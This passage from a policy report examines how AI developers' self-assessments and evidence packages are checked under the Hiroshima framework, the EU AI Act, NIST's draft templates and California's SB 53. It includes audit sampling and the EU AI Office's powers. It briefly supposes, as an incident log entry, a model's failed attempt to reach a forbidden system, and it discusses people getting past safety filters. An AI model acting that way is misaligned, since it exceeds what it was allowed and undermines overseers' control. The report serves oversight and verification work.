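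Neither text works as a test of conformance by itself. The fuller version of the new guidance has yes-or-no questions, but they measure risk. According to the National AI Centre, a Yes to "Does this system operate autonomously?" indicates that a system needs more care. Companies have nowhere to send their answers. The Australian Government still tells businesses that if they comply with the older standard, "they will also comply with international laws". No self-assessment could support such a broad claim, and a company selling in Europe would be unwise to rely on it.

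Of these voluntary tools, the Hiroshima framework is the most likely to be used by large AI developers and the only one whose answers are public. It grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process of 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the reporting. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first round, which began in February 2025. Organisations answered 39 open questions in seven areas, and 24 had submitted reports by late November.

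The reports were hard to compare. They ranged from nine to sixty pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with material on particular models, and one wrote mostly about a specific model. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users. A customer comparing how thoroughly two suppliers test their models would often have found that they had described different things.

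Version 2.0 fixes part of this. According to the OECD (2026), it has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI, and more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by the launch, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, points out that a company still does not have to disclose which risks it faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. It could write several pages about red teaming without revealing whether its testers were looking for rude language or for help with a biological weapon. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some safeguard, but few volunteered which specific risk it addressed.

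The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that OECD staff verify that an organisation comes from an eligible country, answered every question and provided working links, but do not assess the substance of its answers. The organisation attests that its information is true to the best of its knowledge, and a listing on the OECD's site is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The OECD may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Staff don't look for such cases, so a journalist, employee or competitor would probably have to find them.

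### Internal control under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, a self-assessment can decide whether a company may lawfully sell a product. The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Before a provider puts such a system on the market, it must assess whether the system conforms to the Act. For most of the listed uses it does this alone, through the internal-control procedure in the Act's Annex VI, which has three steps:

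1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

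The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, for most of the listed uses, registers the system in an EU database. It keeps the declaration for ten years. If it later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the procedure.

The questions in Annex VI are no more searching than AI Verify's, but a provider that signs the declaration takes legal responsibility for the system's compliance. National authorities can demand the documents behind the declaration, and fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). This gives a compliance manager a reason not to tick Yes for a one-sentence plan. How strong that reason is depends on how often the authorities check, which nobody knows yet because the duties have not begun.

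The requirements for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July, moved this date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts or medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law's stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. Without the standards, each provider would have to decide for itself what the Act means by, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

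This procedure does not apply to frontier models themselves, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on one would have to assess the tool.

### How much regulation relies on self-assessment

Other jurisdictions, like Europe, trust companies to check themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places such as Brazil, Kenya, Canada and the EU, which have no frontier developer of their own but still influence how companies deploy the models. It found self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions, while 30 allowed an independent third party.

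They read the original laws, guidance, strategies and proposals, and recorded each provision separately. This is more informative than counting laws, since one law can contain both strict duties and vague aspirations. They covered four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. If a jurisdiction had nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a finding. Local experts helped verify the results, which are current as of 30 July 2026.

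The figures count provisions, so a sentence in a national strategy has the same weight as an article in a statute, and only 22% of all the provisions in the study were in binding law. The figures also describe what the texts allow, so they don't measure how many companies have carried out a self-assessment or how well. The study did not cover the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. Consistent with the figures, it also found that none of the jurisdictions it covered outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. In most of these jurisdictions, developers' own statements will be the main evidence for some time.

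### What self-assessment does well

Self-assessment costs less than an external audit because it takes only some employees' time, and the company doesn't have to hire an outside firm or negotiate access. The company can also start early. Larkfield could go through the checklist while Lark 3 was still in training, find that it had no real plan for halting a release, and write one before anybody needed it. An external auditor who arrived after the release would find the same gap too late to help the first customers.

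Employees also know things that outsiders would struggle to discover. For example, an engineer who ran the safety tests would remember if the team had dropped two of them to meet a deadline. An auditor would have to notice that the logs were shorter than usual and work out why.

There is some evidence that self-assessment helps. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first Hiroshima reports, notes that several participants unexpectedly found that preparing the report clarified who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff talking to each other. These are the participants' own impressions, they chose to take part, and better communication does not necessarily make models safer. But the account is plausible, because managers who are asked "who decides to stop a release?" may realise they have no answer and agree on one.

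All these benefits depend on people feeling free to answer No. The OECD says that several participants objected strongly when researchers presented a draft scoring system for the Hiroshima reports at a meeting in Tokyo. They feared that rankings would discourage participation and turn the reports into advertising. Companies that might rank badly have an interest in raising this objection, but a company will indeed hide its weaknesses if admitting them would lose it customers. The objection is less convincing for the Hiroshima reports, because one purpose of the framework was to let outsiders compare companies.

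One solution is for a developer to write two versions of its self-assessment, a frank one for its own managers with many "No" answers and a shorter public one limited to claims the developer can prove. Bogen and colleagues similarly treat internal documentation and public disclosure as separate activities with different uses. An assessor who later gets access could ask for both versions and learn a good deal from the differences.

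### How a good result can mislead

**Lenient reading** is the most common problem and the hardest to prove. In the British questionnaire, companies had to judge whether their reporting procedures were "meaningfully transparent", and few companies would say theirs were not. People also tend to agree with a principle more readily than they act on it. Maddocks, an Australian law firm, cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but 29% had been able to put responsible practices in place. A questionnaire that is mostly about intentions will produce results closer to the 78%.

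Self-assessments need a "Not Applicable" answer, but it is easy to abuse. Several organisations in the first Hiroshima round gave it to multiple questions, often for the good reason that they don't train models. Suppose, though, that a developer answers Yes to 90 of AI Verify's 106 checks and No to 16, so 85% of its answers are Yes. If it changes ten of the Nos to Not Applicable, and a customer leaves those out of the calculation, the share rises to 94% even though the developer's work hasn't changed. A reviewer short of time should probably read the Not Applicable answers first and ask whether each one follows from what the product is or only from what the company would prefer not to do.

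**Undated evidence** can make a late document look like an early one. AI Verify's form has a status field and a text box but no date field. If Larkfield wrote its risk assessment in May, two months after releasing Lark 3, it could still tick Yes in June. The assessment would exist, as the check requires, but nobody could have used it to decide on the release.

Total scores cause problems even when every answer is honest. AI Verify has no overall score, but buyers like one. The British tool would have rated each section. Suppose a government department scores Larkfield and a competitor, Northgate, from 0 to 10 in six areas and requires 75% to pass.

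| Area | Larkfield | Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 10 | 7 |
| Data governance | 10 | 7 |
| Transparency | 10 | 7 |
| Fairness | 9 | 7 |
| Security | 9 | 7 |
| Ability to halt a dangerous release | 0 | 7 |
| **Total out of 60** | **48 (80%)** | **42 (70%)** |

Larkfield passes and Northgate fails, even though Larkfield, unlike Northgate, would not know what to do if its model turned out to be dangerous a week before launch. Larkfield's excellent privacy notices raised its overall score enough to offset this weakness, but they would not help in such an emergency.

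Giving the last row double weight helps only a little, because Larkfield then gets 69% and Northgate 70%, which most buyers would regard as a tie. A better method is to set a minimum score for each critical area before adding up the total. With a minimum of 5 for halting a release, Larkfield fails whatever it scores elsewhere. The department would have to choose only a few critical areas, because if all 106 checks had a minimum, almost every company would fail over something trivial. It would also have to examine the halt plan itself, since a developer that knows which answer decides the contract has a strong incentive to interpret that question in its own favor.

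## The minimum evidence package

A buyer who wants to examine a developer's plan for halting a release, not just the developer's answer about it, has to ask for documents. If developers choose what to send, one might send a model card and another 300 pages of test logs, which are hard to compare. Assessment schemes can avoid this by listing the documents and records (artifacts) that every applicant must provide. The shortest list a scheme accepts as sufficient for a claim of conformance is its artifact minimum.

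The main benefit is that developers are easier to compare, since they all cover the same points. The list also sets a minimum, so a developer without test logs fails, however well its staff explain themselves. If several customers accept the same list, developers save money too, because they can write one dossier and reuse it. But the minimum easily becomes the most that developers provide, because a developer that knows which seven documents it needs to pass has little reason to prepare more.

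The people who write the list can make each field *required*, *recommended*, *conditionally required* or *optional*. Required and recommended fields work like "shall" and "should" in other standards. A developer must fill in a conditionally required field only if a stated condition holds, and is not expected to fill in an optional one. Conditions allow one list to serve very different products. For example, a privacy policy matters a great deal for medical records and hardly at all for photographs of galaxies. Conditions are also a weak point, because the developer usually decides whether they hold.

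### NIST's draft template

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a good example. It contains templates for the documents that developers publish about their datasets and models. NIST released it in July as AI 300-1 and calls it a "zero draft", a thorough first version of a standard that NIST will hand to private standards committees.

NIST invited comments until 16 September 2026 for a "possibly final" revision, which it appears not to have published by early December. It plans to submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the joint AI work of ISO and IEC. The text could change again there, so a developer that claims conformance today should name the July draft.

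A document conforms to the base template if it meets three rules:

- It contains every required field, filled in.
- Each field it contains holds the information that the template describes, and nothing irrelevant.
- Any information that matches a field appears in that field, or the field links to it.

The last rule stops a developer from mentioning a poor test score only in an introduction that few people read, but the developer can still omit the score.

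Anyone may also write a *profile*, a version of the template for a particular use, such as medical data. A profile can add fields and raise a root field (one of the template's main headings) from optional to recommended or required, but it can't lower a root field's status. A developer that claims conformance must state whether it conforms to the base template or a particular profile. The draft includes a default profile for models, which is stricter than the base template.

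| Root field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under set terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
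| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST asked reviewers which parts of the templates developers should have to fill in. In the July draft, published ten months later, one of the eight fields for models is mandatory.

### What the default profile requires, row by row

The default profile divides the eight root fields into subfields, which makes 71 rows. Only three are always required: the identifying descriptors, a brief description of the model, and a version number for the document itself. (The version number row has two cells in the wrong columns, but the intention is clear.) Another six are conditionally required, 17 recommended, 17 conditionally recommended and 28 optional.

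The six conditional requirements have little to do with safety. They cover version information, usage rights, the licence, attribution notices if the licence requires them, a retirement date if the developer has set one, and, if the developer chooses to report several groups of test results, a label showing which task each group belongs to.

An assessor would look first at these rows:

| Row | Designation in the default profile |
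|---|---|
| Evaluation metrics and results | Recommended |
| Third-party evaluation | Optional |
| Robustness to attack and unfamiliar conditions | Optional |
| Risk and impact analyses | Recommended if the public already knows of harm from this model or similar ones |
| Incident reports | Recommended if the model was already in use |
| Change log | Optional |
| Adherence to frameworks and codes of conduct | Optional |
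| Internal review processes | Optional |
| Quality control of the documentation | Recommended |

The last three rows come under governance, which has four more subfields. The profile recommends one of these, documentation practices, and the other three (stakeholder consultation, funding and terminology) are optional. None of the governance rows is required.

The condition for a risk analysis is a poor fit for frontier models. The first model able to do something dangerous has no public record of harm, and a company that keeps its incidents quiet may not have one either. In both cases, the developer can omit the analysis and still follow the recommendation.

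Some of the differences between the dataset and model profiles are hard to explain. The profiles require a risk analysis for a dataset if the public already knows of harm from it, but only recommend one for a model in the same position. They also require a version number and release date for a dataset that outsiders can access, but only recommend them for a model. The model profile's general row on version information is conditionally required and refers readers to fields 1.7.1 and 1.7.3 for the conditions, but field 1.7.1 is a web address and field 1.7.3 does not exist. These look like slips that the next revision will correct, but until then two assessors could disagree about whether a model's document needs a version number.

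### The shortest document that conforms

Larkfield, the invented developer of the coding agent Lark 3, could satisfy the base template with one line naming the company, the model and the version. To satisfy the default profile it would need slightly more:

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Lark 3, by Larkfield |
| Description | A language model for writing code. It takes in text and produces text. |
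| Version information | Version 3.0, released on 27 March |
| Licence | A link to Larkfield's terms of service |
| Documentation version | 1.0 |

Larkfield could then truthfully attest that its document conforms to the default profile of the July draft. From the document, a safety assessor would learn what the model is called and on what terms people may use it. The assessor would still not know:

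- whether anyone had tested Lark 3 for dangerous capabilities, or on which version
- what the tests found, and whether an outside team had repeated them
- what prevents a customer from using Lark 3 to attack a computer network
- who approved the release, and whether that person had seen the results
- whether Lark 3 had been involved in any incidents
- what Larkfield had changed since March

The assessor couldn't conclude that the answers are bad, either. Larkfield may have tested the model very well and left everything out.

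The draft covers a model's architecture and parameters but not the system around them, so even a document with all 71 rows filled in would have a large gap. For example, the draft excludes filters that check the model's output, which may provide most of a coding agent's protection. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is less mature, and they invite suggestions for widening the scope. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an advocacy group, asked NIST for clearer guidance on this when it commented on the earlier outline.

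### The case for a thin minimum

The draft gives good reasons for its modest requirements. It is meant for public documentation, which Amironesei and Dunietz expect to be less thorough than what a company gives to regulators or its own staff. Detailed evaluation results can help customers choose a model, but they can also help attackers misuse it. Documentation takes time, which matters to companies that release updates every few weeks. The template also has to suit any organisation and any kind of model, so a rule that makes sense for a frontier developer might burden a university that has trained a model to recognise birds.

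This is convincing for the base template but less so for the default profile, because an organisation that finds the profile too strict can use the base template or write another profile.

The more practical reply, given in a footnote, is that an assessment scheme can always make a recommended field compulsory. A government department could do this with one sentence in its tender, requiring the default profile and adding that bidders must also fill in the rows for evaluation results, risk analyses and incident reports. The footnote doesn't cover third-party evaluation and the change log, which are optional rather than recommended, but the department could make them compulsory in its own profile.

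A developer can complete a compulsory field without providing useful information. The row for evaluation results covers a model's effectiveness for its intended use, so Larkfield could fill it with excellent scores on coding problems. A profile for frontier models would need a more specific instruction, such as "For each severe risk in the developer's safety framework, give the version tested, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the score." A buyer should also find out who wrote the profile, because the draft does not prevent Larkfield from writing a very lenient one and claiming conformance to it.

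### The European and Californian documents

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has longer lists. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. However, the code itself, the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Nvidia, which signed the American accord in September, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

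The Model Documentation Form is one of the two most relevant documents in the code. Providers of general-purpose models use it to record each model's architecture, size, licence, distribution, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. They can use another format if it contains the same information. They must keep the documentation up to date and retain old versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

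Different readers see different parts of the Form. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. For the computing power used in training, the AI Office gets two significant figures, national authorities get the order of magnitude, and companies building on the model get nothing. Those companies receive their information without asking, and the provider should answer their further questions within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Limiting the detail each reader gets is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, and an evidence package for safety could do the same.

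Developers give the AI Office a **Safety and Security Model Report** only for the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that justification would no longer hold, and how the developer decided to proceed. It also covers the relevant test results, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and every safeguard and its limitations.

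The Model Report also contains a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, including the topics it should refuse and the standing instructions it receives. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* cites OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as existing examples. Such a document would be very useful to an auditor judging whether a system operates "as intended", because the developer wrote down its intentions before the audit.

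A developer without these documents is not necessarily in breach, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report that gives the developer's website address, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their own safety frameworks. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

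*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and on government bodies to verify what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The table compares the contents of the four documents. For SB 53, it shows the duties that apply to large developers.

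| Evidence | NIST default profile | EU Model Documentation Form | EU Model Report | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version identity | Enough to identify the model | Name, public versions, dates, proof of authenticity where available | Every version on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ | Release date |
| Intended use | Recommended | Intended or prohibited uses | Past and expected use | Intended uses and restrictions |
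| Design and training | Recommended | Detailed | High-level description | Not required |
| Risk assessment | Recommended in some cases | None | Full, with reasons for accepting the risk | Summary |
| Test methods and results | Recommended | None | All relevant results, with methods and samples | Summary |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | None | Available reports, and the access evaluators had | Extent of involvement |
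| Safeguards | No field of their own | Only the filtering of training data | All, with their limitations | Only as steps taken under the framework |
| Release decision | No field of its own | None | How the company decided, and why | Not required |
| Incidents | Recommended if the model was in use | None | Separate reports to the AI Office | Separate reports to the state |
| Changes | Optional | Updated form, with old versions kept | Updated report | New report for a substantially modified model |
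| Main readers | Public | Regulators on request, and companies building on the model | AI Office | Public |

Of the four, the Form is the most thorough on how a developer built its model, but it is almost useless for judging whether the model is dangerous. It recommends 400 words on the training process and has no field for a test score. This is by design, since the code covers severe risks in a separate chapter, but a buyer who receives a complete Form might easily mistake it for safety evidence.

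The Model Report comes closest to what a safety assessor needs. Its main drawback is that few people can read it. A hospital that wants to buy the model, or a journalist checking a company's claims, may have to rely on whatever the company chooses to publish. Everyone can read the Californian report, but the important parts are summaries. A developer could write "our evaluations found no significant uplift for novices" without showing how many novices took part or what they had to do.

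Preparing for both jurisdictions should take a developer less than twice the work of preparing for one. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, draws mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. It has sections on what model reports should contain and when to update them, so a developer can use it as a starting point for a single set of documents for both.

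### A package for a frontier model

The package proposed here has seven artifacts. It combines the depth of the European code with details an assessor would need, namely who reads each artifact and when it expires. Removing any artifact would leave an important claim without evidence. Asking for much more, such as a full account of the training data, would add cost and secrecy disputes but do little to show whether the developer kept its safety promises.

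| Artifact | Claim it supports | Who should see it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version identity | The evidence is about the system that customers use | Everyone: name, number and date. Auditor and regulator: fingerprints of the weights and settings | At any change to the weights or settings |
| Risk assessment | The developer examined the severe risks before release and had reasons to accept what remained | Auditor and regulator: all of it. Public: a summary | When one of its assumptions fails, or after six months |
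| Test protocols and raw results | This version got these scores under these conditions | Auditor and regulator: all of it. Public: methods and scores, without hazardous details | When the weights or tools change, or after six months |
| Safeguards | These protections were running and withstood this much attack | Auditor and regulator: all of it. Customers: the protections they must maintain themselves | When a setting changes, when someone gets past them, or after three months |
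| Release decision record | A named person approved this release after seeing the evidence | Board, auditor and regulator | Never as a record, but it covers only one release |
| Incident log | The company notices failures and fixes the causes | Board, auditor and regulator: all of it. Public: serious incidents | A copy is out of date after 30 days |
| Change log | Nothing relevant has changed since the tests, or staff tested it again | Auditor and regulator: all of it. Customers: changes that affect them | At the next change |

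Most evidence about a model should expire when something changes. It also needs a fixed expiry date as a fallback, because testers and attackers learn new techniques even when the model stays the same. The six-month limit matches how often the European code generally expects updated reports on a developer's most capable models. The three-month and 30-day limits are judgements, and an assessor with experience of a particular developer might well choose others.

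An expired document is still worth keeping because an investigator may need it years later. If Lark 3 scored 12% on a test in March, the record of that score stays accurate after the document expires, but it can no longer be used to infer that Lark 3, as customers use it now, lacks the dangerous skill. The European ten-year retention period is a reasonable default for the whole package.

A cryptographic hash is better evidence of **version identity** than a name and number, because a company can change a model without renaming it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. The European Form accepts a hash if the developer distributes the model's files and a web address if it offers the model as a service. The address is much weaker evidence, because the developer can serve a different model from it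 the next day. An auditor should be able to watch the developer compute the hash on the servers that customers use. The settings, including the standing instructions, filters and permissions, should have a separate hash.

The **risk assessment** should state the conditions under which it expires, as the European Model Report does. If it only rates the risk as "moderate", nobody can tell when it has become wrong. Suppose Larkfield accepts the risk of cyberattacks because Lark 3 "cannot complete an intrusion without expert help". If an outside team later gets Lark 3 to complete one alone, the assessment has expired, even if Larkfield signed it only a week earlier.

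Raw results are more useful than summaries because small details can change what a score means. The European code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose a model makes 400 attempts at a test of hacking skill and fails 20 of them only because a tool crashed, which makes it look less dangerous than it is. Five random transcripts have about a 23% chance of including at least one of those crashes, while 60 have over a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more, but it might not think to if the first five look normal, so an auditor should have all 400. The package also needs a protocol dated before the test, so that the auditor can see whether the developer changed the scoring after a bad result.

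The case for secrecy is strongest for safeguards. Publishing the phrases that a filter blocks would help people evade it, but an auditor needs those details to judge the filter. The evidence should include failed and successful attempts to get past each protection, and the hours attackers spent on them. It should also show that the protections were switched on in the version customers received.

A **release decision record** can be two pages long. It should show who made the decision and when, which results they had read, what conditions they attached, which version of the safety framework applied, and who disagreed. To prove that nobody wrote the record afterwards, the developer could send a hash of the signed version to an outside body on the day of the release. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the developer later produced the record, anyone could check that it was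 the same document. The public doesn't need to read the record, and staff might be less willing to put their objections in writing if they expected them to be published.

An empty **incident log** may mean that a company had no incidents or that it didn't look for any. The log should also show how much use the company monitored, how many alerts staff examined and how they closed them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers of systemic-risk models who follow the code must track, document, report and address serious incidents throughout a model's life. They can base the log's format on the Commission's reporting template of 4 November 2025, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The log should go beyond the template by including near misses,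 such as a model's failed attempt to reach a forbidden system.

The **change log** probably takes the least work of the seven, and without it nobody can apply the expiry rules to the others. Suppose Larkfield gives Lark 3 a web browser on 14 April without changing the weights. Scores from tests of the model without tools are still valid for that purpose. The hacking tests have expired because they were run without a browser, and so has the risk assessment if it assumed that Lark 3 couldn't reach outside websites. Larkfield now needs new hacking tests, a revised assessment, a check that its filters work on web pages and a fresh decision to release. If it skips these steps and keeps no change log, an assessor who arrives in June will find a complete set of documents from March, all accurate when written, and may not discover that several have expired.

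## How a regulator reviews the evidence and acts on it

Several documents in Larkfield's file have expired, but a reviewer who only checked that each document was present would still pass the file. Finding the problem takes further checks, most of them slower and more expensive. The EU's rules set out what its regulator may demand but not how its staff should review the answers, so the order below follows ordinary audit practice.

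### Reading the file

The reviewer first checks that the submission contains all seven artifacts, that every compulsory field is filled in, that each document is dated and signed, and that the files open. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a digital document counts as not received if it is unusable, contains malware or has a signature that the Commission can't verify, though the sender gets a chance to fix the problem. The completeness check takes a few hours and catches missing documents but not false ones.

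Next, the reviewer compares the documents with each other. In Larkfield's file, the model card is older than the released version, and the risk assessment assumes no access to outside websites even though the sales page advertises a web browser. This comparison takes little effort and can find expired evidence even without a change log, but it fails if all the documents are based on the same wrong information.

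The reviewer can then look for exaggeration by tracing a few important claims back to the original records. For example, Larkfield might claim that its filters withstood 40 hours of attack by outside experts, when the timesheets show that the outside team worked for 25 hours and the engineer who built the filters spent the other 15 testing them. The reviewer should also pick a bad result from the raw logs and check whether it appears in the report, because tracing the report's claims won't uncover results that Larkfield left out.

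### How many records to read

Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 release records from the past year, one for each new model, filter or setting that reached customers. Its policy requires a safety test before every release. The reviewer doesn't have time to read all the records, so draws some at random and counts how many lack the test.

If a share *p* of all the records fail, the chance that one random record passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all pass is:

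(1 − *p*)^*n*

The reviewer wants a sample large enough that, if 5% of the records failed, the chance of finding no failures would be below 5%. That chance is 0.95^58, or 5.1%, with 58 records and 4.8% with 59. So if 59 random records show no failure, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the records fail. For a different failure limit *p*, the required sample is *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 divided by *p*. When there are few records, the formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary. If Larkfield had only 200 records, 51 would be enough.

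Requiring a clean sample is hard on good developers. If only 1% of Larkfield's records fail, a sample of 59 will still include at least one failure about 45% of the time. The reviewer can instead allow one failure and draw more records to compensate. The chance of finding at most one failure is:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If the reviewer allows one failure, the sample must grow from 59 records to 93 to keep the chance of passing a developer with a 5% failure rate below 5%. A developer with a 1% failure rate then passes about 76% of the time, up from 55% when no failures are allowed. The reviewer has to choose between the two rules before starting. If the reviewer finds a failure in the first 59 records and then reads 34 more, the developer gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls from 95% to about 92.5%.

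None of this works if Larkfield chooses the records. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 fail. A random sample of 59 would contain no failures only about twice in a million draws, but Larkfield could easily pick 59 of the 800 good records. The reviewer should therefore draw the sample, preferably from a list that Larkfield didn't write for the review, such as the automatic log of the servers that deliver updates. A team that skipped the test may have skipped the paperwork too, and then the release would be missing from the release records. The reviewer may also want to check some releases that seem suspicious, such as any from the week of a competitor's launch, but should leave these out of the calculation because they weren't chosen at random.

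The method is also unsuitable when one failure would be catastrophic. With a 5% limit, 1,000 records could still include almost 50 failures. This may be tolerable if a failure means a late signature, but not if it means that Lark 3 ran without the filter that stops it from helping to attack a power grid. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 records fail, the reviewer would need a sample of about 30,000 records with no failures, far more records than Larkfield has. It makes more sense to read every record for the few controls that prevent the worst outcomes, and to sample the records for the other controls.

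### Interviews, repeated tests and findings

Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. The reviewer might meet alone with the engineer who ran the hacking tests and ask what result would have made her stop the release. If she didn't know that she could stop one, the developer hasn't put its plan for halting a release into practice. But people misremember, and some fear for their jobs, so the reviewer should look for a record that supports what they say.

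The EU's AI Office cannot compel an interview under the articles of the AI Act that contain its main powers over these models. It can send written questions or invite the company to a "structured dialogue", where the company would presumably choose who attends. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets Commission officials inspect a company's premises and question staff there. For AI models, the Office depends more on people coming forward. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public, and companies that build on someone else's model.

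Repeating a test lets the reviewer check a result directly. Suppose Lark 3 succeeded in 48 of 400 hacking attempts in March, or 12%. The reviewer runs the same test and gets 60 successes, or 15%. A model's answers vary from run to run, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of three points. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a score of 25%, so a score that high would suggest that Larkfield had tested a different version, used weaker tools or scored the attempts differently.

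Scoring a test requires judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that refuses a task is able to do it. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but a reviewer who counted refusals as failures would get a lower score from the same transcripts. A repeated test also has the same blind spots as the original, so a reviewer with enough time should try a harder version as well.

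The reviewer then grades the findings, because a developer that receives an unsorted list of 30 problems may fix the easy ones first. Certifiers of management systems distinguish major from minor nonconformities in roughly this way:

| Grade | Meaning | Example at Larkfield | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A control is missing or doesn't do its job | Nobody repeated the hacking tests after Lark 3 got a browser | No attestation until the reviewer has checked the fix |
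| Minor | An isolated lapse in a control that works | One release record lacks a signature | A plan with a date, which the reviewer checks later |
| Observation | No breach yet, but trouble is likely | Only one engineer knows how to run the tests | Larkfield decides |

Several minor findings about the same control can add up to a major one.

At follow-up, the reviewer should check that Larkfield has fixed the cause as well as the particular failure. Larkfield could run the missing hacking tests within a week. But if staff missed them because the product team can add tools without telling the safety team, they will miss the tests for the next tool too. The reviewer can find out whether the cause is fixed by returning after three months and checking a new sample of releases made since the fix.

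### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to compel answers from developers since 2 August 2026. The Commission still calls its informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not sufficient.

The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91 of the AI Act, is to request the documentation that developers have to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false answer. Lawyers may answer for a developer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

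If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Under the implementing regulation, access can cover the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't study their tests and prepare the model for later ones. It may appoint outside experts, and must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

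Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that a developer comply with its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for better documentation straight away, but it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to a recall, which is a much more drastic step. A developer can also offer commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, which can make them binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

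Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

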